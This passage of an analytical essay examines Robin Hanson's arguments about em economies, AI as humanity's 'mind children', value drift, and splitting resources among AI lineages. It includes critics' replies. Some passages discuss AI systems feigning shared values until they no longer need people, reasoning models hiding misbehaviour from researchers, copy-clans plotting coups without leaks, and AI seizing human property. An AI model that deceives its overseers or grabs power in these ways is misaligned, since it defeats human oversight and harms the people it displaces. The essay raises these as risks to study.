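Hanson says he writes about ems as an expert on facts, not values, but Caplan pressed him for a judgement and published it on Econlib (2016). He rated possible futures on a scale from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, giving 2 to one in which humanity never develops AI and eventually dies out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em era. If biological humans died out a year after ems arrived, the score would fall only to 4.9, though he added that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if the whole future is enormously valuable. Caplan thought human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, however many ems survived. They disagree partly about whether ems count as our descendants, but Hanson's rating also depends on ems having good lives.

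Hanson argues that poor ems needn't suffer hunger, illness or exhaustion, and that they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Since nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would carry less shame. Retirement would also be cheap, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A copy that costs $6,000 a year at full speed would cost about $6 a year at a thousandth of that speed. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes a harsher ending, in which an em that can no longer earn its keep "dies" when someone erases it. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He thinks they would see this much as people see forgetting a party.

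Human experience of poverty is an imperfect guide to em poverty. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty don't romanticise it as some others do. But much of the harm of human poverty comes from hunger and disease, which ems could avoid. The ems' own opinions would also be weak evidence, since lenders would have picked people who accept hard and short lives. Such people may be happy, or may be willing to work whether or not they are happy.

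Caplan asks why employers wouldn't motivate ems with pain. Hanson answers that employers rarely use it today, which suggests it doesn't work well in skilled jobs. Caplan replies that employers rarely use it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard out of fear. Hanson also argues that owning slaves would bring little profit when free ems work for barely more than they cost to run. This removes one motive for slavery, but an owner might still use fear to get more work out of each copy. In 1994 Hanson warned that a single stolen copy could lead to millions more, "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". Protecting ems from this would require finding hidden copies, which decentralists consider hopeless when the purpose is to ban replication.

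The defence also relies on the number of ems. A thousand people whose lives are each worth 50 units of wellbeing have a total of 50,000, while a million ems whose lives are each worth 1 unit have a total of a million. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it repugnant to conclude that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Someone who cares about average wellbeing will also reject that conclusion. Even someone who accepts it should worry that 1 is so close to zero. If the typical em's life were worth −1 instead, copying would produce a loss of a million units, and the market wage would be the same.

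### Taxing copies instead of banning them

Hanson would rather have politicians tax copies and compensate the losers than forbid copying. In the example, the 1,000 workers lose $54 million a year and the owners of other capital receive $2.97 billion more, so a tax of less than 2 percent on that gain would cover all the lost wages. Taxing the copies themselves would be more awkward. Hanson notes that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also concedes that political systems often fail to make deals that would benefit everyone.

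The last row of the table shows the effect of limiting copying. If the law allowed only 10,000 workers, the wage would stay at $27,850, but output would be about 95 percent lower than it could be. Most of the lost output would have gone to the upkeep of the extra copies. When a reader of Caplan's critique asked what ems would produce and for whom, Hanson replied that most of the output of a subsistence economy is what its workers need to subsist, which for ems means things like computers, energy and cooling. After upkeep, the free economy has about $3 billion left and the limited one about $364 million. The limit still reduces what is left by almost 90 percent, so Hanson's claim that it forfeits a great deal of value doesn't depend on counting ems' lives as valuable. But a worker who owns no capital and doubts that compensation will come has good reason to vote for the limit.

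Hanson thinks delay would do harm of its own. Computers would keep getting cheaper while a law held ems back, so the first ems would be cheap to copy as soon as the law ended. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then take nearly every job before anyone else could enter the market. He therefore expects a later transition to be more sudden and more unequal. Critics of a pause on AI training have the same worry about what happens when it ends. Hanson also expects weak enforcement to create a large black market, and he thinks strong global limits would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

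### Property law as protection for humans

People who can't earn wages would live on what they own, so they would need the law to protect it. Hanson compares them to today's pensioners. Workers could rob pensioners but rarely do, partly because the same laws protect workers' own savings and partly because many pensioners are their friends and relatives. He also observes that short people don't plot to murder tall people in their sleep. If they did, some other group might be next. Wars usually happen between peoples who live apart, so he advises letting ems live, work and trade among humans. He thinks it would be unwise to treat ems as property or tax them especially heavily.

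Barnett makes a similar argument about AI systems that don't share human goals. He doubts that any single system will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He instead expects such systems to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, which could leave humans better off because specialization benefits both sides. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with Hanania, Hanson likewise says that a powerful AI among a million equals would have to avoid provoking the others. He adds that companies are already superintelligences of a kind, and that competition and law keep them reasonably well behaved.

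Barnett's two arguments are in tension. If AI drives human wages below subsistence, AI systems will have little reason to buy human labour. They could still pay to use people's land and capital, but peace would then depend on their continuing to pay for something they might be able to take. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce for a related reason, so their case for AI property rights does not support free copying.

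Caplan thinks Hanson's assurances fail on Hanson's own assumptions. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property, he calculates, the chance is around 40 percent per human year, which implies about 100 generations a year. With 25-year generations and minds running 1,000 times faster than ours, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18 percent in one year and 87 percent in ten. Nobody knows the risk per generation, but even a stable em society could be dangerous for people who live so much more slowly. Hanson partly agrees, saying that instability in em civilization would limit how long slow retirees can expect to survive.

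Humans' influence would also shrink even if nobody stole their wealth. Caplan argues that people who owned most of the economy would be "ultimately in charge" even if they did none of the work. Hanson is less confident, and when a reader of Caplan's critique suggested that humans would control the ems, Hanson pointed to how little control shareholders have over public companies. Humans also wouldn't own most of the economy for long if they spent part of their returns while everyone else reinvested all of theirs. If the economy doubles every month and humans spend a tenth of their returns, their wealth grows about 1,800-fold in a year, but their share of the total falls to 44 percent of what it was after one year and 19 percent after two.

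Humans' growing wealth gives them a wide margin of safety in affording manufactured goods. After that first year, ems could confiscate 99 percent of what humans owned and still leave them almost 18 times richer than at the start. Land is different, because its price would rise with the number of ems who wanted it. A person with plenty of money but a tiny share of total wealth could be outbid for farmland.

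A majority can also take a minority's property while keeping property laws in force for itself. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority, which ran much of the country's commerce, and his government gave many of their businesses to supporters. The economy suffered badly, as one would expect from Hanson's argument, but the risk hadn't deterred him. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect a state to show less restraint towards people it no longer needs as workers, soldiers or taxpayers.

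### Clans of copies

Hanson's comparison with short and tall people assumes that loyalties cut across groups, but copies of one person might be much more united. Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An organization could find an em with the right skills and loyalties, save a copy, and start new workers from that copy as needed, erasing each one before experience changed its loyalties. The workers might accept erasure because the group and its goals would survive them. Shulman thought such groups might override human values, though their ability to coordinate could also help solve global problems.

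This would weaken a safeguard against coups, because plots that need many people who decide independently usually leak. If 1,000 plotters are copies of one em and would all make the same choice, and that em has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance of keeping the secret is 99 percent.

Hanson expects strong clans too. In *The Age of Em*, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages, and clans are the main units of finance, legal liability and politics. He thinks making each clan liable for its members would make ems more trustworthy, and that rival clans would limit one another's power. But he also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate cities and firms, with a lot of resources going into lobbying, and says ems would need strong policies against nepotism. He describes a competitive economy with many large political blocs. Humans there would need the blocs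 to stay divided, or at least to agree that human property was worth protecting.

Clans also complicate the wage argument. A clan that controlled a trade could make fewer copies and charge more, as a monopoly does. Wages fall to cost only if enough clans compete for the same jobs.

### An economy with nobody in it

If ems have good lives, a poor but crowded economy may still contain a great deal of happiness. That happiness would disappear in Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers. An em might begin by buying a module that does arithmetic better than it can, then others that plan and negotiate. Each step saves money because modules that use a common format are easier to combine than parts of a private mind. Eventually a network of modules does all the work and no conscious mind remains. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a world "a Disneyland without children" because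 nobody would be there to enjoy its marvels.

The same competition that displaces human workers would displace ems. If each replacement cuts the cost of running a worker by 5 percent, 14 replacements cut it by about half. In the example, the wage would then fall to $3,000, while an em that insisted on staying whole would still cost $6,000 to run. Its pay would not cover that cost, so it would need savings or charity to survive.

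Hanson replies that brains are too tangled to take apart like this. He expects ems to allow only a limited set of adjustments, which might weaken an interest in art, sex or parenthood but probably wouldn't remove any major human capacity. When a commenter on Caplan's critique suggested keeping the intellect and deleting self-awareness, Hanson answered that no known part of the brain could be cut out with that result. The commenter doubted that people could learn to emulate a whole brain without also learning how to alter it. Philosophers who think that anything with the right functions is conscious can add that a system that kept those functions would keep its experiences. But a market of separate modules might do the same work without having the functions of a single mind.

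The protection Hanson describes would last only until someone learned to redesign minds. In 1994 he said the upload era would end when people could merge copies, split off parts of minds or build human-level AI cheaply. AI systems built from scratch don't have this protection at all. Nobody knows whether any of them are conscious, so an economy of such systems might have no conscious workers from the start. Such an economy could still enrich its human owners, but the workers' wellbeing would be no reason to let them multiply.

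### Where nobody can enforce property

Hanson (1998) also models competition for resources that no one can own until they reach them. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists spread from star to star, and each star goes to whoever gets there first. A colony grows for a while, then spends its resources on launching N "seeds" towards other stars. If A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the colony can expect G = N/A successors.

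At the front of the expansion almost every star is still free, so G depends only on how many seeds survive. If G is above 1, some colonies can leave sooner or travel in a riskier way without dying out. These colonies pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1 and colonies have nothing left to give up for more speed. A colony that launches a million seeds then has one successor on average, and the rest die on the way. Colonists who spend resources on anything other than expanding fall behind. Hanson finds that colonists at the front may leave vast resources unused across large regions, since few of them stay.

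Secure ownership could prevent this waste by removing the need to hurry. In a mailing-list message that March, however, Hanson wrote that enforcement would be very difficult, because the resources needed to catch someone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A decentralist can fairly blame the waste on missing property rights rather than on markets. But to supply those rights, someone would have to allocate the stars in advance and stop anyone from leaving early, which is a coordinated limit on replication. Hanson also finds that colonists with the preferences this race selects for wouldn't leave the solar system until economic growth there had slowed. People might therefore have time to agree on who owns what, unless someone less patient left first.

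## Whether AI systems count as our descendants

Advocates of limits treat value erosion as a loss that competition among AI systems would cause. Hanson gives two reasons to doubt this. He thinks AI systems will be humanity's descendants, so people should accept their strangeness as they would that of distant great-grandchildren. He also thinks human values would change beyond recognition even without AI. If he is right on either point, preserving today's values is a weaker reason to restrict how AI systems replicate and compete.

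### The mind-children argument

Hanson argued that AI systems are our descendants in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), whose title borrows a phrase from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He uses "genes" to mean any part of a person that codes for their own behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these parts were mostly DNA, but he argues that in humans they have mostly been culture for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers now give AI systems human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy, so that the systems fit in among people. AI systems that help build their successors will tend to pass these tendencies on. In his view, they therefore carry people's "genes" into the future, which makes them descendants. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, including very different ones, so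 Hanson calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AI systems for being strange.

He means this literally. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, a 2026 interview, he defines a descendant as something in the future that arose from you and has features you passed on to it. He adds that evolution made animals wary of rivals living alongside them, even cousins, but indulgent towards their offspring. He thinks people who compare AI to an approaching alien fleet are applying their wariness of rivals to something that doesn't exist yet and will exist only if people make it.

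In Quillette, Hanson compares this mistake to banning space settlement. Space is much bigger than Earth, so its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. But everyone's lineage is still on Earth, so there is no rival group of space people to oppose yet, and those who banned settlement would only hold back their own descendants. Similarly, human minds occupy a small part of the range of possible minds, and AI would let people's descendants spread across the rest.

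The comparison shows that nobody can have a feud with people who don't exist, but people could still have a reason to avoid creating an enemy. A gardener can foresee trouble with bamboo before planting it. The cases also differ because settlers would move away, while AI systems would start out using the same land and electricity as people.

Hanson allows that some hostility might make sense for those who expect their descendants to do badly in space. With AI, this exception could apply to much of humanity. A few companies build the leading models, and Laufer and colleagues found model families drifting towards English-only use. By Hanson's standard, someone whose language and customs barely appear in the training data has less reason to regard these systems as heirs.

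### Three meanings of "descendant"

Calling something our descendant can mean that it came from us, that it also resembles us as a result, or that we have reason to care about it as parents care about a child. Hanson's argument needs different meanings at different steps:

| Step in the argument | What "descendant" has to mean |
|---|---|
| AI systems aren't invaders, because people will have made them | It came from us |
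| AI systems carry human culture forward | It came from us and shares our traits |
| Natural selection favours helping descendants | It passes on enough of our traits |
| People shouldn't be hostile to AI systems for being strange | We have reason to care about it |

The conclusion also requires the claim that shared culture gives people a reason to care. Origin and resemblance don't seem to be what matters in families. Parents can love an adopted baby who has none of their DNA and has not yet learned anything from them, while a sperm donor may feel nothing for children he has never met.

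In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, the person who reposted the commentary objected that people could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design their child. Hanson's definition partly answers this, since a bomb shares almost no traits with its designers. But under that definition, whether AI systems count as our descendants depends on which traits they share with people and how reliably they keep them.

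Most parents whose daughter grew up to reject their religion, their politics and everything they find beautiful would still love her and be glad she had been born. This supports Hanson's claim that strangeness is not enough to justify hostility. However, her parents would still stop her from poisoning someone, and they wouldn't have to give her their house, so caring about a descendant is compatible with limiting what it may do.

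An AI system could learn human culture thoroughly, but talk warmly about friendship and democracy only until it no longer needed anyone's help. It would have come from people and, for a while, would behave like them. But Hanson defines inheritance by what codes for behaviour, and this system's warmth would come from a plan to deceive, so it would have inherited much less than it appeared to. People may be unable to detect this, since reasoning models have already learned to hide misbehaviour when researchers penalized them for showing it.

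*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson discussed a similar worry with the AI researcher Katja Grace. Hanson pointed out that adults pressure children to act as if they share adult values, and that children eventually come to hold them. He expected the same of AI systems. He also argued that people don't know which of their own motives are basic, so they have little ground for saying that an AI system behaves well for the wrong reasons. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because children have human brains and remain weaker than adults for many years, which gives adults time to see how they are turning out.

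A third kind of successor might keep human laws, jokes and music but feel nothing. It would share most of the traits on Hanson's list, yet nothing could go well or badly for it. Grace told Hanson that a world where an unfeeling process just made a number go up would lack what she cares about. He replied that experience might be cheap to add, and guessed that people would pay at least 5 percent more for a cook or chauffeur that could feel. Grace suspected that people might prefer servants that felt nothing.

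Even if Hanson is right about customers, they can influence only the systems they buy. AI systems that work for other AI systems might have no buyer who cares, which would make Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers possible again. Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that he wants future beings to be about as content as most humans have been, or to find their lives about as meaningful. An unfeeling successor could not meet this standard, no matter how much culture it inherited.

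### What natural selection's approval is worth

Hanson writes in Quillette that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones. But natural selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything, because the theory only describes which traits spread. People routinely ignore what would spread their own traits. A man could pass on far more of his DNA by donating sperm often, but hardly anyone thinks that gives him a reason to do it.

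Using selection as a guide to action would also justify terrible things. Suppose 10 billion people each share half of your cultural traits, and a trillion AI systems could each share a tenth. The people carry the equivalent of 5 billion full copies of your traits, and the AI systems would carry 100 billion. By this measure, it would be better to replace people with AI systems, even if that began with killing everyone. Hanson doesn't accept this, so he must care about something besides the spread of traits.

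Hanson gave a more careful version to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy everything of value. In Lantz's account, Hanson said that people often can't tell what they want, and that a theory predicting a preference might give them some reason to endorse that preference. He calls a group a fertile faction if promoting it spreads your genes or culture, as promoting your family or region does. Your own generation is an infertile faction, because favouring it over later ones passes nothing on. He also counts biological minds and people who stay on Earth as infertile factions, so he doubts that loyalty to biological minds makes sense.

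Hanson adds that creatures loyal to their lineage will outcompete creatures loyal to their present form. This is a plausible forecast, but it doesn't show that anyone should want that outcome. Advocates of limits can accept the forecast, since they fear exactly this selection against those who hold on to what they value. Some e/acc supporters try to derive values from physics in a similar way, and they also have to explain why anyone should want what a natural process tends to produce.

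### Values that would change anyway

Hanson's other argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are descendants. In 2012 he responded to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted AI developers to work out how to give AI stable and desirable goals before building very capable systems. He described three long trends: humanity's power has grown, that growth has sped up, and values have changed faster when power grew faster. People therefore increasingly share their lives with younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike, whether or not those generations are machines. He called people who would prevent unwanted value change through thorough central control "value totalitarians", though he conceded that their approach deserved consideration.

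Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, made the same argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training an AI system reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson thinks this reasoning applies too broadly, because it would cover any future beings shaped by training or selection. If those beings were divided into a small "us" and a big "them", and nobody could predict what they would want, people would have to prevent the big group from ever existing, even if it was human. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, or that people will lose all influence over AI early on, since they may have a long time to reward some behaviour and discourage the rest.

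If human values would change anyway, a future with AI should be compared with a future without it, not with one that preserves today's values forever. Suppose that 60 percent of what people now value would be gone after 10,000 years without AI, but 90 percent would be gone within a century with AI. AI would then be responsible for 30 percentage points of the eventual loss, and also for most of the loss in the 9,900 years before that. Comparing AI with future humans reduces the loss attributed to AI, but eliminates it only if human values would change as much and as fast without AI.

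Hanson and his critics disagree about how much human values have changed. Grace suggested that a core of them, such as enjoying one's experiences, has stayed much the same. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He told Mowshowitz that they would object that we have abandoned their gods, disrespect our elders, indulge ourselves and put romance before family duty. Mowshowitz thought that an ancient Greek would approve of much of today's world after the initial shock, and said he would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought that human biology keeps human cultures within bounds he can accept, and AI systems would not have that biology.

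Hanson also pressed Grace on what exactly she wanted to preserve. Someone might accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, or losing music if people still enjoy something difficult and expressive. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that whatever you value, you have a reason to preserve it. Her reply seems sufficient for the worst cases, such as a future in which nobody enjoys anything, because nothing on Hanson's list would survive. People may still disagree about whether a future without hip hop is a loss.

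The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that the speed of change matters most. Lantz paraphrases him as saying that people can accept each generation changing by 1 percent, even though the changes eventually add up to a large difference. If each generation keeps 99 percent of the previous one's values and nothing restores the rest, about 37 percent remain after 100 generations. That takes 2,500 years with 25-year human generations, but only 25 years with three-month AI generations, the faster pace that Lo and Zhao consider.

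Hanson asks why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved have experienced. Clock time may not matter to beings who live quickly, but a person who is thirty when the change begins would be fifty-five when most of the inherited values are gone, and would have to live with the results.

### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as alien and threatening because it is different. He wrote that "hate" and "intolerance" were not too strong for their attitude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers him in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

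Carlsmith grants that people have a long history of mistaking difference for danger. He shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling the values of future beings, and thinks people who work on AI safety should take it seriously. He also doesn't want to freeze today's opinions, since that would leave no room for moral progress. But he argues that some differences justify fear. For example, if Bob likes to murder and you don't, you can reasonably want to keep power away from him.

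Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about the past and that, even without AI, human values would drift until people today would find the future worthless, even after careful reflection. He argues that this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to seek more influence over it, and would not justify accepting an equally worthless future with AI.

Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost any beings would be glad that nobody had given them different values, even beings who wanted to maximize suffering. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more like them. If Aristotle could have learned why slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this defence of value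 change, because he denies that reasoning has driven much of it. He seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection and that we should follow their example by leaving the future alone.

Hanson sometimes describes control over AI values as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith replies that choosing which being to create does not brainwash the one you didn't create. The person who reposted the 2012 commentary made a similar point, that developers shape an AI system's values whichever method they use, so choosing the easier method is no more respectful. Carlsmith acknowledges that his reply fits current practice less well, because developers retrain models that already exist.

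His other complaint is that Hanson's arguments mostly leave out violence. People fear that AI systems will have worthless values, but also that these systems will kill them, overthrow their governments and take their property. Being someone's descendant doesn't make a creature safe. In 1512, for example, the Ottoman prince Selim forced his father from the throne and then had his brothers killed.

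Hanson expects AI systems to be peaceful because developers will train them for human roles and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems that fit into the human economy will share human values, and that he takes for granted that the law will still protect people when AI systems hold most of the hard power. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that AI systems may never unite against humans, just as clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces but have too little in common to try. Another replied that if none of the AI systems cared about people, people might fare about as badly even if the systems fought each other.

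### Partiality toward one's own kind

Hanson told Mowshowitz that people tolerate much greater differences in their grandchildren than they would in AI systems. Mowshowitz accepted that he is partial to humans and thought he should be. Hanson replied with his point about infertile factions, that this kind of loyalty does nothing to spread a person's genes or culture. According to Lantz, Hanson instead observed to Aaronson that society has strong norms against partiality towards one's own race or gender, and asked how partial people should be where AI is concerned.

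The comparison with race is partly apt, since people have often justified cruelty by calling others less than human. But racists exaggerated or invented differences between people who were alike in the ways that matter. AI systems may really differ from people in whether they feel anything or in what they want, and nobody yet knows how much. Aaronson said that accepting them as moral equals is a larger leap than any people have had to make about one another.

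Partiality towards humans also doesn't require believing that humans are superior. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, more intelligent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought people could reasonably take humanity's side even if the aliens had calculated correctly. Others reject this as speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species. A moderate partiality would let people refuse to be replaced but forbid them to mistreat AI systems that can suffer. It is enough to support a ban on autonomous replication, but it doesn't justify every use that people might make of the systems they control.

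### Extinction and an AI civilization

Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that killing humans would be "pretty bad". In the 2026 blog comment where he put a low chance on AI killing everyone soon, he apparently also called killing living things bad, all else equal, but estimated that a successful AI civilization would have high value even without any humans. This fits the ratings he gave Caplan, in which the early extinction of biological humans barely lowered the score of an em future.

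Mowshowitz asked Hanson how bad an AI future would have to be before he wished nobody had built AI. According to Lantz, Hanson answered that he would have to prefer a future in which humanity lived some years longer and then died out. He found such judgements hard to make. A vast, uniform future would disappoint him, but one with many complex, interacting parts would look interesting.

The end of humanity could be bad because people would die or because good future lives would never happen. A flourishing AI civilization might make up for the loss of those future lives, but it wouldn't help the 8 billion people who had died. Someone could agree with Hanson about the value of such a civilization and still support limits that protect people while it develops. Even if those limits delayed it by a century, that would be a ten-millionth of the billion years it might last.

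Hanson would answer that the delay might never end. His greatest worry is a world system competent enough to enforce rules that stop humanity and its descendants from expanding. The disagreement is then about lock-in, or whether a delay would become permanent, and deciding whether AI systems are our descendants does little to resolve it.

### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

Hanson also worries about human values changing without AI. He fears that selection among cultures has become too weak to keep their values useful, whereas advocates of limits fear that selection will remove what people value.

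He explained the idea to Info-Tech Research Group by picturing cultures as points that must stay inside a moving region where cultures thrive. Staying inside is easier if there are many cultures, badly adapted ones die out, the region moves slowly and each culture changes little at random. Three centuries ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of roughly a thousand people each. Famine and war destroyed those that adapted badly, and most tried not to change. Today a few large cultures remain, and wealth and peace protect them. The economy now doubles about every 20 years instead of every 1,000, so the region moves about 50 times faster. People also admire those who try to change their culture.

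Hanson predicts that cultures will drift into habits that harm them, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest example. Insular groups such as the Amish, whose numbers have doubled about every 20 years, might then inherit the world. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would reach 8 billion in a little under 300 years. Birth rates are weaker evidence of drift than he suggests, since people may have fewer children because they can now choose, and may be better off by their own standards.

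AI could end the shortage of workers if people let AI systems multiply. But Hanson warns that AI systems sharing a single culture might drift too. People could cause this by restricting AI systems out of fear, or by shielding them from markets out of affection. He thinks capitalism might prevent it if every part of the AI world, including government, ran on capitalist lines.

This theory is hard to reconcile with the claim that value change under AI is no special loss. Hanson says people should want the future to inherit from them, and should be sad if the groups that replace them abandon democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. Those groups would be human, so he accepts that competition can destroy something valuable even when humans win. The same standard applies to AI systems, however clearly they descend from us. His remedy may not meet that standard, because a government run for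 profit has no obvious need for elections.

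## Diversity of AI lineages as a hedge against moral error

Hanson fears that a few large cultures could drift into harmful habits with no healthier cultures left to replace them. Decentralists can make a similar case for having many AI lineages. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, and a central authority over AI replication would probably fix one set of them. If it chose badly, the mistake could last as long as its power did. Lineages with different values would insure against this, since one of them might be right where the authority was wrong. This argument works whether the right values are those that are true regardless of what anyone thinks or those that people would accept after long reflection.

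Diversity might help in three ways. Each set of values could get a share of the world's resources, so that the right ones aren't left with nothing. People could compare the results and move towards the values that turned out better. Or lineages could trade, each giving up what it cares about less. Free competition doesn't guarantee any of these.

### What splitting resources is worth

Suppose there are three lineages, exactly one of which holds the right values, and the chances that it is the first, second or third are 50, 30 and 20 percent. Count the future as worth 1 if the right values control all resources and 0 if they control none. If value is proportional to the share they control, giving everything to the likeliest lineage is worth 0.50 on average. Splitting resources in proportion to the chances is worth

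0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

Splitting does worse because each unit of resources given to the third lineage has a 20 percent chance of doing good, rather than the 50 percent chance it could have had.

The result changes if returns diminish. Suppose value rises with the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the resources is enough to achieve half of what is possible. Backing the likeliest lineage is still worth 0.50, but splitting in proportion is now worth

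0.5√0.5 + 0.3√0.3 + 0.2√0.2 ≈ 0.61.

| Shares of the three lineages | Value proportional to share | Value rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| A third each | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 66%, 24%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Splitting in proportion beats backing only the favourite if value rises with the share to a power below about 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1, some split is still best, but the favourite's share of it grows as the power rises.

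Whether extra resources bring diminishing returns depends on the values they serve. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and keep the Earth would be nearly satisfied with one star out of the hundred billion or more in the galaxy. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can do twice as much good with twice the resources. Splitting resources therefore protects modest aims much better than expansive ones.

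Many people would prefer to split resources even if value were proportional to them, because splitting guarantees the right values at least a fifth of the total, while backing the favourite has a 50 percent chance of leaving those values with nothing. MacAskill warns that this caution may not carry over to cosmic stakes, because people are used to resources with sharply diminishing returns, such as food and housing, for which a safe share is better than a gamble on everything. He argues that if value keeps rising in proportion to resources across the galaxy, a real chance of a nearly perfect future is better than a guaranteed acceptable one.

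MacAskill adds that a good future may require getting many things right at once, which is more likely if successes tend to occur together. Suppose a future is worthless unless it treats both animals and digital minds well, and each group has a 50 percent chance of being treated well. The chance that both are treated well is 25 percent if the outcomes are independent, but 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together. A single decision-maker might link the outcomes in this way. MacAskill says he feels torn because he shares the liberal presumption against central control.

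Mistaken lineages may also do harm, not just waste their share. In the example, proportional splitting leaves an average of 62 percent of resources with lineages that hold the wrong values, compared with 50 percent for backing the favourite. If returns follow a square root and harm is proportional to the resources in the wrong hands, splitting is still better unless full control by the wrong values would do at least about 0.9 times as much harm as full control by the right values would do good. A lineage that tortured digital minds might well do more harm than that.

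### Moral theories as property owners

Philosophers have studied a similar problem on a smaller scale, where one person is unsure which moral theory is true. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 percent confidence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. If, under each theory, a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other, giving everything to global health has an expected value of 3.4 per dollar, compared with 3.08 for a 60/40 split. But many people feel she should split the money.

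Lloyd's approach treats each theory as an owner. The theory that favours health gets 60 percent of her money, the other gets 40 percent, and each decides how to spend its share. The theories can also make contracts. If one favours her doing climate research and the other mostly favours her donating money, the first can buy some of her working hours from the second.

A related proposal, the moral parliament, gives each moral theory delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. In Bostrom and Ord's version, delegates bargain as if a motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, so even a small group has something to offer. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to choosing the values of AI systems.

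These proposals support splitting even when value is proportional to resources, so a decentralist who accepts them doesn't need to assume diminishing returns. But splitting gives up some expected value, and the intuition behind the proposals may be unreliable. Lloyd concedes that when people are unsure about facts, proportional splitting looks like a bias. Investors often put four fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when offered the reverse. He finds the moral intuition more robust, and argues that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. But the investors' mistake would be easy to repeat with AI. If resources were divided equally among lineages, the values with the most lineages would get the most resources, however unlikely those values were to be right.

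Splitting resources can also defeat everyone's purposes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a flooding quarry with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Someone with enough bricks to block one shaft is torn between a theory that values all the animals equally and one that values a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe. Using half the bricks on each shaft would kill every animal. Leaving both shafts open would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, the second-best outcome under both theories. Kaczmarek and his co-authors conclude that the theories must cooperate as well as receive fair shares.

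All of this concerns a single decision-maker dividing its own resources. It gives a central authority a reason to hedge, but it doesn't show that power should be divided among many independent lineages. To reach that conclusion, a decentralist must also argue that a central authority wouldn't hedge, or would hedge badly.

### Learning which values are better

Diversity is worth much more if people can learn from it. Suppose they use 10 percent of the resources in the example to try out all three lineages, then give the rest to whichever proves right. If the trial always works, the result is worth 0.90, even when value is proportional to resources. If they sometimes learn nothing and fall back on the favourite, the trial is still worthwhile as long as it succeeds more than one time in nine.

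A trial can reveal facts that bear on values, such as whether people living with a lineage are happy or want to leave. It is less useful for settling ultimate aims, because two people could agree on every consequence of a flood and still disagree about whether a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's.

Success in competition is especially poor evidence about values. Dale and Saad examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that people have less reason to trust their values because natural selection shaped those values without tracking what is right. They illustrate this with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill produced the belief. The belief might be true, but the person no longer has grounds for holding it. Similarly, if an AI lineage's values spread because they led to more copies of its systems, their popularity is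 no reason to think they are correct.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial. If they are sound, they also weaken the case for an authority that locks in present human values, since evolution shaped those too. They support the decentralist's claim that nobody knows which values are right, but undermine any hope that free competition will reveal them.

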